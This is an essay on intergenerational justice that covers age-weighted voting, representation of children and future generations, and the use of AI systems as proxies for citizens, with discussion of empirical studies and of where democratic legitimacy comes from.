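A rule can treat age groups unequally at any one moment and still treat each person equally over a lifetime, because everyone who lives long enough is young and then old. By contrast, a rule that gave men seven votes and women one would always be unjust, because hardly anyone would experience both sides of it. Juliana Bidadanure develops this argument in *Justice Across Ages* (2021), and it is the best reply to the comparison with the three-fifths compromise.

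It also gives a different answer to Berlatsky's question about people who die young. On Moyn's scale, with one election each decade, someone who votes from twenty until their late eighties gets 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 votes. Someone who dies at sixty has cast 22 of them, or 79%. Under equal voting, the same person would have cast four votes out of seven, or 57%. Over whole lives, giving people their heaviest votes when they are young therefore favours those who die early, as long as the weights depend only on age and not on a group's life expectancy.

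But equality over whole lives is not enough. *The dictatorship of the elderly* (Moyn, 2026) describes Anthony Trollope's novella *The Fixed Period*, in which every citizen of an island enters a college at 67 to prepare for being put to death by 68. This law is monstrous even though it treats everyone identically over their lives. Bidadanure also requires that people of different ages who are alive together be able to live as equals, without one group dominating or marginalising another. Giving people's votes less weight at eighty might pass this test if they kept other means of being heard, but taking the vote away altogether would be much harder to defend.

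The whole-life argument also assumes that each generation gets the same deal, and it runs into trouble where generations differ.

- People who are already old when a scheme starts pay its costs without having had its benefits. Someone who turned sixty on the day Moyn's scale took effect would have voted with an ordinary vote in youth and would now have three votes against a young person's seven.
- Generations differ in size. If 10 million people in their fifties face 6 million in their twenties, equal voting favours the older group for as long as both are alive. Moyn's scale would give them 40 million and 42 million votes, which is nearly even. Whether that corrects an unfairness or creates one depends on whether fairness applies to generations or to individual voters.
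- Generations differ in fortune. A worker who waits for older colleagues to retire may get the same turn at the top thirty years later. But if houses have tripled in price meanwhile, or the pension fund is empty, waiting will not make up the loss.

The third difficulty also affects Moyn's bargain. A 25-year-old who pays for generous care in 2030 is relying on the parliaments of the 2070s to provide the same care, and people not yet born will elect many of those parliaments' members.

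### Votes for children, age limits and quotas

Children have no votes. About 73 million people in the United States are under 18, and Fishkin (2025) describes their representation as "virtual" because they depend on what other people choose to do for them. Lowering the voting age to 16, as Austria did in 2007, helps only the oldest of them. Some writers would therefore give parents an extra vote for each child.

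Philippe Van Parijs considered both this and taking votes from the elderly in a 1998 essay, *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*. He judged such schemes by whether they would lead to fairer outcomes between generations. Angell finds this test hard to accept because it makes democracy valuable only for its results. The test also sets a risky precedent, because if expected results can justify taking votes from the old, they can justify taking them from the young whenever the young seem likely to vote for more debt.

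Parents know their children and usually care about them more than any official could. But a parent given three extra votes for three children might use them to support lower taxes this year rather than the children's future. To represent children's preferences more faithfully, Stephanopoulos (2025) proposes giving their votes to the youngest adults in the same small area. If an area has 150 children and 100 voters aged 18 to 29, each of those voters would cast an extra one and a half votes. A 19-year-old may well share more opinions with a 16-year-old than the 16-year-old's parents do. But it is hard to see what preferences a two-year-old has to represent, and the parents have a much better idea of what the child needs.

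Changing who can hold office is less radical than changing who can vote. Moyn wants age limits and says the exact age, 65 or 70, is negotiable. The American constitution already sets minimum ages of 25 for the House, 30 for the Senate and 35 for the presidency, so an upper limit would not be the first rule to exclude people by age. But a limit of 70 removes older politicians without bringing in young ones, since a party can replace a 74-year-old senator with a 66-year-old.

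Youth quotas act more directly. Uganda reserves five seats in parliament for young people, about 1% of the total, and Rwanda reserves two. Bidadanure supports quotas, partly because young members may raise problems that older ones overlook and partly because their presence shows that young people count as equals. The evidence that younger mayors choose different policies from older ones gives some support to the first reason. A few members of a large parliament are unlikely to have the same effect, however, because they don't control budgets as mayors do. Members in reserved seats may also depend on party leaders for their careers, and so be reluctant to disagree with them.

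### Why the unborn are a different case

MacAskill's post *Age-Weighted Voting* argues that because generations overlap, giving the young more power also gives somewhat more weight to the people who come after them. This argument is plausible for a reservoir that a 25-year-old will use until 2085 and then leave to others. It fails when a policy benefits living people of all ages but harms people born later. For example, if a government borrowed for eighty years to pay for free university places, every voter under thirty would have a selfish reason to approve.

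Young people can speak for themselves and correct a youth representative who misunderstands them. In a democracy, voters choose their representatives and can dismiss those who serve them badly. Unborn people can do neither, so only people alive today can appoint or remove anyone who claims to represent them.

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies affect which people meet and when they have children, and therefore which individuals exist a century later. A representative of the unborn therefore has no fixed set of constituents and can only speak for whoever turns out to exist. Those people will also disagree with one another, so a commissioner for the people of 2150 would have to decide whether to side with those who want cheap electricity or those who live beside the waste from generating it.

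There is still a good case for representing future people where their needs are predictable. A guardian can protect a baby without its permission because nobody doubts that it needs food. Similarly, people in 2150 will need drinkable water and working institutions, whatever else they want. The case is much weaker on questions where values might change.

### Commissioners and committees

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, to lead it. He could demand information from ministries and give the Knesset his opinion on bills in a dozen or so fields, including the environment, education and health. He had no veto, but he was entitled to reasonable time to prepare an opinion. When a government was in a hurry to pass a bill, he could use this time to delay it, which gave him some power to bargain over its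 contents. The Knesset did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post. Members complained about the cost and felt the commission interfered too much in their work.

Hungary's office had more legal power. In 2008 its parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as ombudsman for future generations. He investigated complaints from the public, commented on bills, took part in court cases and could press authorities to halt projects that threatened serious environmental damage. His work often concerned particular power stations and building sites, where residents also had an interest and could bring him evidence. In 2012 the government merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office. The advocate for future generations became a deputy with fewer staff and much less freedom to act without the chief ombudsman's approval. The government presented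 the merger as a simplification, while critics saw it as part of a wider weakening of independent checks. Hungary's new constitution, which took effect at the same time, includes promises to preserve natural resources for future generations.

In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to set long-term goals and consider later generations when they make decisions. A commissioner advises these bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons, but the commissioner cannot overrule it.

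The best-known case is a plan for a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over a billion pounds. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued publicly that it failed the Act's tests. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road against the planning inspector's advice. He said he would have refused it on cost alone, so it might have failed without the Act or the commissioner, though the Act's supporters often claim the decision as a victory. Courts have also been reluctant to enforce the Act's broad duties. When campaigners used the Act to challenge a school's closure, a High Court judge found its terms too vague and aspirational to help them.

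Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each electoral term, the government sends parliament a report on long-term questions, and the committee replies. The committee also studies new technologies, but it rarely handles bills. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament from different parties, so they can take what they learn into other committees and into government. That influence is real, but it is hard to name a law that would have been different without the committee.

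Offices with the power to obstruct a government have lasted less well than those that mostly advise. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and Hungary's government was weakening many other institutions at the time. Still, the pattern is what one would expect. A commissioner who delays a popular project annoys current voters and ministers, while the future people the office protects cannot defend it, as when the Knesset let its commission lapse.

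A government could make such an office harder to abolish by writing it into the constitution. That would protect a good commissioner from an impatient parliament, but it would also protect a bad one. If living people could not remove the commissioner, the commissioner would be accountable to no one, since unborn people cannot give instructions.

### Speaking as a resident of 2060

Researchers in Japan have tried to change how ordinary people deliberate, without creating a new official. In Future Design, a method the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped develop, some participants take the role of people living several decades from now and argue on their behalf.

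In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and Saijo tested the idea in a laboratory. Groups of three chose between two ways of earning money, one of which paid them more but reduced what the next group could earn. In ordinary groups, 28% chose the option that spared the next group. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked one of the three to speak for future generations, even though that person had no veto and nobody from the next group was in the room.

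The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, used the method in 2015 to discuss its plans for 2060. Some groups of residents deliberated as themselves, and others imagined they had travelled to 2060 at their present age. The present-day groups tended to start from current problems and complaints, while the future groups proposed more ambitious projects and paid more attention to the town's strengths. The groups then negotiated a joint set of priorities, which kept many of the future groups' proposals. Yahaba's government has since used the method in its official planning.

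Participants keep their own age, so a 70-year-old in Yahaba imagines being 70 in 2060. The method doesn't depend on how long participants have left to live, and it doesn't take votes away from older people, so it avoids most of the objections to Moyn's proposals. It is also cheap enough for a town council to repeat.

The results of Future Design are open to question because participants who know that the organisers want them to think about the future may simply oblige, and the sums in the laboratory were small. A resident who argues for higher water charges in a workshop may still vote against them when the bill arrives. Better experiments would not remove another difficulty. The residents of Yahaba had to guess what people in 2060 would want, based on the values of 2015, and nobody will be able to tell them whether they were right until people are living with the plan.

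## How an AI system would find out and represent human interests

The residents of Yahaba who spoke for the people of 2060 relied on a few meetings and their own imaginations. An AI system could interview everyone in a town, keep all the answers and speak for each resident whenever the council met. It would have to collect evidence of what people want, model each person or group, combine the results into one decision, and then act on it. A mistake at any step carries into the next, and the people it affects may not notice.

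### What people say, think and need

Suppose a town must divide its water budget between replacing old pipes and keeping bills down. A resident who tells a pollster that she wants lower bills is stating a wish. If she learned that the old pipes were lead, she might change her mind, and whatever she concluded would be her considered wish. Her interest is what is good for her, such as not drinking lead, and she has that interest even if she never thinks about pipes. Even a considered wish can differ from a person's interest, as when a smoker knows all the risks and still wants to smoke.

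An AI proxy acts as a delegate if it follows people's stated wishes and as a trustee if it follows their interests. It could also follow their considered wishes, by predicting what they would say if they learned and reflected more, though most people never will. Nearly all tests of AI proxies concern stated wishes, because researchers can compare a prediction with a person's answer but have no similar record of a person's interests.

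### Collecting evidence

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) compares several ways of finding out what a public wants. An ordinary poll takes quick answers to fixed questions from a sample of people. A deliberative poll gives the sample information and time for discussion before asking again, so it shows what the public might think under better conditions. On online platforms such as Polis, participants write their own statements and vote on one another's. Language models can also interview people and summarise their answers on a scale no council's staff could manage.

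These methods can give different results for the same town. Residents who have to choose between lower bills and new pipes may choose lower bills, but in an interview the same residents might suggest replacing only the pipes near schools. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, and they would use the results to guide public debate rather than to make binding decisions. That seems right when people have not made up their minds, but if 90% of residents oppose a plan under every method, the choice of method hardly matters.

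Some people also leave much less evidence of their interests than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) points out that people differ greatly in how much they contribute to the text and video that AI systems learn from. If an 85-year-old rarely writes anything online, a proxy would have little information about her unless somebody interviewed her.

Summaries can omit evidence that people provided. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, cite research suggesting that language models summarise the most common points in a set of texts well but tend to miss rare, important ones. If thousands of responses to a consultation complain about bills and only one reports that the water main under the hospital is cracked, the summary might leave out the cracked main.

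### Predicting one person's answers

The best-known attempt to model individuals is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to predict that person's survey answers. The researchers divided the model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the model predicts 66% correctly, the score is about 0.83. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the average score on a general social survey was also 0.83, against 0.74 for models given only people's demographic details. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the score was 0.66.

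Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built AI versions of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The people and their AI versions then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which produced 164 measures on topics such as politics, privacy and hiring. The table compares this approach with simpler ones.

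| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The accuracy figures look high because the measure gives near misses most of the credit. A prediction of 6 when the person chose 5 on a seven-point scale counts as 83% accurate, so a system that gave everybody the average answer could score well without representing anyone. Correlation is a better test of a proxy because it shows how well the model distinguishes people who would agree more strongly from those who would agree less. The correlation of 0.20 means the model mostly fails to make this distinction.

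Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results with data from a long-running German household survey. They gave three openly available models up to several hundred earlier answers from each of 500 people, then tested how well the models predicted those people's answers to 183 further questions. The best correlation was 0.59 and the best accuracy was 78.8%. More information improved the predictions, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and models did better with people's raw answers than with a written summary of them. But the test questions came from the same survey as the answers the models had seen, which probably made prediction easier than in the study by Peng and colleagues. A proxy for long-run decisions would more often have to predict answers to unfamiliar questions, such as how a person would feel about a reservoir nobody has proposed yet.

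Modelling every member may not be the best way to represent a group. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking a model directly for the distribution of a demographic group's answers generally predicted polls better than simulating individuals one at a time. The model predicted moderates best and became less accurate towards either political extreme. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) stresses that group predictions can hide errors about individuals. If a model swaps the opinions of two neighbours who disagree, the town's average stays the same, but each neighbour's proxy votes against that neighbour's views.

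Across the 164 measures, even the AI versions' average answer differed from the real average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten real people would give an error of roughly the same size. A council that wants to know what residents think about pipes could get as good an estimate by asking ten of them at random.

### Whether models resemble the young or the old

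Several studies suggest that language models reflect younger people's views better than older people's. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), Liu and colleagues compared models' answers with those of different age groups in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, work and politics. The models' values were generally closer to those of younger people, especially in comparisons with Americans, though the pattern varied by topic. Telling a model the age of the person it was meant to represent did not reliably remove the gap. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites research in which models most accurately reproduced the preferences of young, low-income moderates who had not finished secondary school.

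These are different kinds of bias, because a model can hold values close to those of the young and still predict an old person's answers correctly, just as a young lawyer can represent an old client. The evidence is limited, and developers have since replaced the models that Liu and colleagues tested. The bias towards young people's values may come from who writes most of the text on the internet. If so, it could change as today's heavy users grow old.

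If an AI system leaned towards the young, this would amount to age-weighted voting that no legislature had debated, with weights that nobody could look up. People who think the old have too much power might welcome it, but it would not reliably help people born in 2090, who may disagree with today's 25-year-olds as much as with today's 75-year-olds.

### Three residents and two fair rules

Even with perfect proxies, the town would still have to decide how to combine their reports. Aino, who is 24 and struggles to pay her rent, wants to spend 10% of the water budget on pipes. Ben, who is 50, wants 30%. Carl, an 81-year-old retired plumber, wants 80%. The average is 40%, but the median, or middle figure, is 30%.

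| Rule | Decision | Gap for Aino | Gap for Ben | Gap for Carl | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40% | 30 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Median | 30% | 20 | 0 | 50 | 70 |

Both rules treat the three residents equally. The median gives the smaller total gap between the result and what each resident wants, and 30% would beat 40% by two votes to one. The average is better for Carl, who is furthest from the others, and it reflects how far away he is. If he wanted 31% instead of 80%, the average would fall to about 24%, but the median would stay at 30%.

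Carl can also bring the average closer to what he really wants by lying. If he claims to want 100%, it rises to about 47%. No false claim would bring the median closer to what he wants. The town therefore has a good reason to use the median if it expects people to exaggerate, but it also has a good reason to use the average if it worries about ignoring strong minorities. Predicting more accurately what Aino, Ben and Carl want would not settle which worry matters more.

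### How much to tell a proxy

People may also represent themselves badly by giving their proxies too little information. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to study this choice. In their model, each of two people has a preferred outcome and decides how much to reveal to an AI representative. The representative begins with a default view of what people in general want and mixes it with what it learns:

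reported view = λ × true view + (1 − λ) × default view

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The final decision is the average of the two reported views. Each person wants a decision close to their own view, but revealing information takes effort, and that effort grows without limit as a person gets closer to telling the representative everything. As a result, nobody reveals everything, and both representatives remain somewhat biased towards the default.

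In a simple example using the functions from Chen and colleagues' simulations, the default view is at 0, Bob's view is at 1 and Alice's is at 3. If Alice and Bob spoke for themselves, the decision would be the average, 2. With AI representatives, Alice reveals about 81% of her view and Bob reveals none of his, so the decision is about 1.2. Bob makes no effort and gets a decision much closer to his view than he would have in a face-to-face meeting, while Alice gets one further from hers.

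If Bob is instead at −1, on the other side of the default, Alice's information would pull the decision away from him, so he reveals half of his own, and she reveals slightly more than before. The decision is 1, the same one they would have reached in person. People with opposing views have a reason to instruct their representatives carefully instead of leaving the work to each other, as people on the same side tend to do.

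People therefore put too little effort into instructing a proxy when their views are close to its default or when somebody else is already arguing for something similar. In a town of 50,000 people, each person's answers would barely change the average, so most would have even less reason to spend an evening instructing a proxy, a problem similar to low voter turnout. If the default is closer to the views of younger people, older residents would have to do more work to be represented equally well.

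In this model, members never lie, because they choose only how much of the truth to reveal. Carl's claim that he wants 100% shows why real people might lie when a system averages their views. Lying may work less well if the proxies have to argue with one another to reach a decision.

### Proxies that argue with each other

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024, was an early system for combining written opinions. Members of a small group each write down what they think about an issue, and the system drafts several statements the group might agree on. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts, combines the rankings and shows the group the winning draft. The members then criticise that statement and the system revises it. Participants often preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

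Lazar and Manuali suspect that statements like these may win support because they are too vague to expose disagreement. They also doubt that politics lacks proposals. A compromise on water bills usually fails because some people would lose money, which better wording would not prevent.

The Habermas Machine still needs every participant to write something each time. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tried to remove this limit by giving each person an AI agent that interviews them once and then speaks for them in discussions with other agents. They first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people had to agree on written rules for large groups of AI agents. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity, which lends some support to the worry about vagueness. The researchers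 therefore had the agents divide a budget between four priorities instead, so that more money for one meant less for another.

They then recruited 746 people in the United States, with quotas for age, sex, race and political affiliation. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget for an AI safety topic, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, their own agent interviewed them and joined the discussion in their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

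On a separate satisfaction questionnaire, agents closed 68% of the gap between the single system and direct participation. They closed 82% of the gap in fairness ratings, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. On the simple ten-point scale they closed only about half of the gap, so the size of the benefit depends on the measure used. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt their agent had been "steamrolled".

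These ratings show that people found the process acceptable, but not that it produced good budgets. Each participant was also the only real person in the discussion, because the other agents spoke for invented people. Participants were evenly split when the researchers asked them to compare having an agent with talking to other humans.

Anthis and colleagues tested what gives an agent influence in another 5,947 simulated discussions. An agent moved the final budget closer to its owner's preference if the owner told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Stating preferences in numbers helped, and honest numbers helped more than exaggerated ones, so the agents seem to have discounted some of the exaggeration.

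Influence also depended on the underlying model. Of the five models, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large had the least. A town could offset some of these advantages by giving all residents the same model and limiting how much each agent may say. But if residents could bring their own agents, those who could afford the best one might get more of what they wanted from a process meant to treat everyone equally.

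### Objections to AI proxies and the replies

Lazar and Manuali accept that elected politicians often represent their voters poorly and that AI proxies might eventually follow people's preferences more faithfully. They think the experiment is worth running, but they object to what would be lost even if the proxies worked well.

One objection is that people who lose out when a language model writes a compromise can't see how it produced the result, as they could with the count in a majority vote. Nobody can inspect the rule the model followed or be sure that no one manipulated it. Lazar and Manuali mention a system based on GPT-4 that assigned each participant a statement on abortion policy. While 84% of participants said their statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally, the other 16% had no clear rule to appeal to.

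Defenders can reply that each proxy could instead cast an ordinary ballot, and officials could count the ballots by a published rule, such as a majority vote. Residents would still need to know why their proxy had voted as it did, but they could read its reasons and change the vote before the deadline. However, few people would check hundreds of ballots a year.

Lazar and Manuali also argue that taking part in politics is valuable in itself, and that people cannot develop civic virtue by leaving politics to a machine. Lavi (2025) is more hopeful, proposing in *One Person, One Bot* that each citizen have an AI agent that reads every bill and votes according to its owner's opinions. The owner decides how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in. Because no citizen could read every bill, Lavi believes such agents would make direct democracy possible for the first time in a large society.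 On this view, the agents would add to participation, since a typical voter currently has no say on most bills. This argument is weaker for town meetings and elections, where people already take part and might stop if an agent could take their place.

Proxies may also freeze people's opinions. A system that interviews Carl once and votes for him for ten years will miss any change of mind. Lazar and Manuali grant that repeated interviews could help, but think the more important loss would be exchange between citizens, which they value in its own right. When Carl hears about Aino's rent, for example, he may change his view because he has understood hers. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people who had an agent changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for those who took part directly. That suggests people can reconsider without speaking for themselves.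 But they were not responding to other citizens, and some of the change may be inconsistency between two attempts at the same task.

The last objection is that proxies may be too similar. One traditional argument for majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies when voters are each more likely to be right than wrong and make independent errors. If 1,001 such voters are each right 52% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but only 52% of the time if they all use proxies that make identical errors. With real proxies, the majority's accuracy would fall between the two, because their owners' instructions would differ. Using several models would help, as it does in forecasting, unless they all fall back on similar defaults.

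Lavi also worries about privacy and about people feeding false information to the agents, and would keep basic rights and constitutional rules harder to change than ordinary laws. That would limit the damage from a bad vote and prevent the proxies from deciding everything. Whether representing people accurately would give the proxies a right to decide anything is a separate problem.

### Acting when the instructions run out

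After the proxies agree to spend 30% of the water budget on pipes, somebody still has to choose which pipes to replace. Halfway through the work, a drought might make it cheaper to build a new reservoir than to repair the old network. The residents said nothing about reservoirs, so an AI system that carries out their decision has to work out what it implies in that case.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this with the work of judges. A judge who faces a new kind of case looks for a pattern in earlier laws and rulings and extends it. When several patterns fit equally well, the judge has to choose between them by appealing to values such as fairness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Caputo quotes, wrote that rules for the future are difficult to make because of "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim".

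Better forecasting might reduce ignorance of the facts, but the residents' aim would still be indeterminate. The vote for 30% might have expressed a wish for safe water, which would favour the reservoir, or a wish to limit spending, which might not. If the AI system chooses between these readings itself, it becomes a trustee rather than a delegate, perhaps without anyone noticing. It could ask the residents, and probably should for a decision as large as a reservoir. But it could not ask about every valve, and many small choices together can determine what kind of water system the town has in 2060.

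Caputo also describes practices that limit judges' freedom. Judges explain their decisions, and later judges can rely on those explanations. A town could similarly require a public record of each case that an AI system's instructions didn't cover and how the system decided it. Residents could then correct a pattern they disliked before it had shaped forty years of building. Like the median, this wouldn't guarantee good decisions, but it would make some kinds of bad ones easier to find.

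### People who have stated no wishes

People not yet born have given no interviews, votes or complaints for an AI system to learn from. The system can reasonably infer some of their interests, such as clean water, but it has to assume their wishes. A system trained on what people wrote before 2026 might produce a convincing speech on behalf of someone living in 2150, but the speech would not be evidence of what that person wants. The people who stood in for future residents in Yahaba had the same difficulty, though everybody in the room could see that they were guessing.

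One proposal is for an AI to work out what people would want if they were wiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would follow what he would want if he knew more. The system would also work out what people would want if they had reflected more, and would act where their extrapolated wishes agreed.

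Basing an AI system's goals on what people would want on reflection avoids locking in present opinions, which people might reject if they knew more. It also doesn't require any moral truth beyond those reflective wishes. But it assumes that there is a reasonably definite answer to what a person would want after a great deal of thought, although someone who read the same arguments in a different order might reach a different conclusion. It also assumes that people's reflective wishes would agree often enough for the system to be useful, and that a wiser version of a person has authority over the actual one.

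Bentham's Bulldog defends the last assumption with the example of a poisoned drink. If you wouldn't want to drink it once you knew about the poison, you have a reason not to drink it now. The example is convincing because it changes only your knowledge of the facts. It is less clear that you have a reason to adopt values you would reach only after a thousand years of philosophy. You might come to accept that the best future is an enormous population with lives barely worth living, even though that prospect would horrify you today.

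Bentham's Bulldog replies that people who care about having consistent moral beliefs should welcome the reflection that makes those beliefs consistent. The reply adds that if there are no moral facts to discover, an AI that is good at philosophy has no reason to force consistency on people who don't care about it. This second claim assumes that the AI will reason as its users would, rather than in whatever way its training rewarded.

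Yudkowsky's proposal would also be very hard to check. Researchers can check a model's prediction of Carl's view of the pipes by asking him, and the tests by Peng and colleagues show how often such predictions fail, but they can't check a prediction of what he would believe after thinking for a thousand years. Yudkowsky's method also starts from the people alive when the system runs. The protection of people born later would therefore depend on how much the living, on reflection, would care about them, which is probably quite a lot.

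Bentham's Bulldog instead proposes that if there are objective moral truths, AI systems good enough at philosophy should find and follow them, even where people disagree. If there are none, the systems should decide as though they were a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the views people would reach after ideal reflection. As an illustration, Bentham's Bulldog supposes that 50% would be totalists and 20% would hold critical-level theories, on which an extra life improves an outcome only if its welfare is above a certain threshold. The remaining 30% would hold person-affecting views, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, so creating more happy people is not in itself an improvement. Nobody knows what the real percentages would be.

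Small changes in the number of seats could change the outcome of a vote. In the earlier choice between 10 billion people with high welfare and 1,000 billion with very low welfare, totalists would vote for the larger population, which has more total welfare, and critical-level theorists for the smaller one. If the two futures contain entirely different people, supporters of person-affecting views might abstain, and the totalists would win by 50 to 20. If creating the larger population also required sacrifices from people already alive, supporters of person-affecting views would oppose it, and the vote would be tied at 50 each. But if totalists had 48 seats, supporters of person-affecting views 31 and critical-level theorists 21, the totalists would lose that vote by 48 to 52. The seats depend on a prediction of the result of an ideal reflection that nobody has carried out, so an error of two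 percentage points could determine how many people ever live.

Bargaining might reduce this problem. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that ordinary human values could govern the Earth and its surroundings while AI systems used distant parts of space to create as much value as possible. Such a deal would work for theories that differ over which places matter. It would help much less with a nuclear waste repository, because there is only one site and its risk of a leak is the same under every theory.

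The parliament is based on the idea that moral views deserve influence according to how many people would hold them after reflecting. This is a democratic idea, but the voters are hypothetical, and a real person who dislikes the result has no seat. If the seats reflect what people alive in 2026 would conclude, people born in 2150 are represented only through other people's moral views. Under a strict person-affecting view, they may hardly count, because large policies change who is born. A policy that leaves them with polluted water has not made anyone worse off if different people would have existed without it.

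An AI system could reduce the guesswork by interviewing each new generation as it grew up and adjusting the seats. People born in 2060 could then have a say in how the town runs its reservoir in 2080, but not in their great-grandparents' decision to build it.

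## Who has the right to decide, and who answers for it

Suppose an AI system knew exactly what everyone in a town wanted and picked the reservoir that suited them best. A resident who disliked the choice could still ask what gave the system the right to make it, and could ask the same about a wise old unelected mayor. Philosophers disagree about where this right, or legitimacy, comes from.

### Good results or a fair procedure

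On one account, the right to decide comes from good results. In *Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Authority and Legitimacy*, Trejo-Mathys describes theories that defend democracy because it tends to arrive at policies that are just or serve the common good. Anyone who defends democracy this way has to consider whether another system might arrive at such policies more often.

On the other account, the right to decide comes from a fair procedure among equals. People who disagree have to live under the same laws, and none of them is entitled to impose a view on the rest. A vote respects this even when the majority makes a mistake. The losers have a reason to accept the result because they had the same say as the winners.

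Neither fair procedure nor good results convincingly explains by itself who has the right to decide. If a parliament set the pension age by tossing a coin, it would treat every citizen's opinion equally because it would ignore them all, so people must want more from a procedure than fairness. A decision-maker who justifies their authority by results has to show that the results are good, and people often disagree about that.

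Suppose an unelected elder, an elected president of 82 and an AI system each propose raising the pension age to 70. If only results matter, the elder or the AI system might have a better claim to decide than the president. But that claim needs evidence, and none of them has a record of good decisions with fifty-year consequences. Someone who cares only about results should therefore hesitate to give any of them sole control over long-run policy.

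On the fairness account, the president has the right to decide, even badly. Being 82 does not weaken that right, since voters knew his age. It would be weaker if his staff had hidden a serious illness, because voters would not have known whom they were choosing. The elder has no such right, and neither does the AI system unless a parliament votes to give it the job. Parliaments already do something similar with central banks, whose officials set interest rates without asking voters. But a parliament can usually change the bank's goal, or amend the law if the bank does badly. If it surrendered both powers to an AI system, later voters would have no say in a choice earlier voters had made.

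### "What makes you boss?"

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but he denies that this gives those people authority over anyone else. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Jason Brennan, a philosopher who favours giving more power to well-informed voters, gives an everyday example on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. His sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but she has no right to force him to eat it.

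Estlund thinks that knowing best does not give experts the right to rule, because people can reasonably disagree about who knows best. He thinks a claim to authority must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, though not from unreasonable ones. Writing at Cato Unbound (2006), he considers a proposal to give economists or college graduates extra power. He thinks the proposal fails because some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups decide better, even if the doubters turn out to be wrong.

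The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people about just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), and said that there can be legitimate bosses, but that "because I know best" isn't enough to make someone a legitimate boss. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", when true, is a far better reason than "because there are more of us".

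Caplan has a point if everyone can tell who is speaking accurately. But when a retired president, a professor and an AI company all claim to be accurate, a citizen cannot tell which of them is. An election lets people choose among them without first agreeing on who is right.

Estlund's objection applies equally to a council of elders and an AI decider. Even if Cicero is right that old people deliberate well, that would not entitle them to rule. The objection doesn't apply to an elected old leader, whose claim to office rests on votes. Rule by seniority can also be defended as fair over whole lives, whether or not the old are wise. A 25-year-old citizen of Sparta could accept the council of over-sixties as a system of taking turns, though most people in Sparta weren't citizens. An AI decider can't be defended this way, because the people it governs will never get a turn in that role.

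Brennan accepts that expertise gives nobody authority. He argues for rule by the informed because he thinks incompetent people should not have power over others, an argument that Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses. A defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens can object to an electorate that does the same. This principle would justify removing an AI system that makes up facts or a president who can no longer follow a briefing. But it only rules candidates out. If five competent candidates remain, it gives none of them a right to govern the others.

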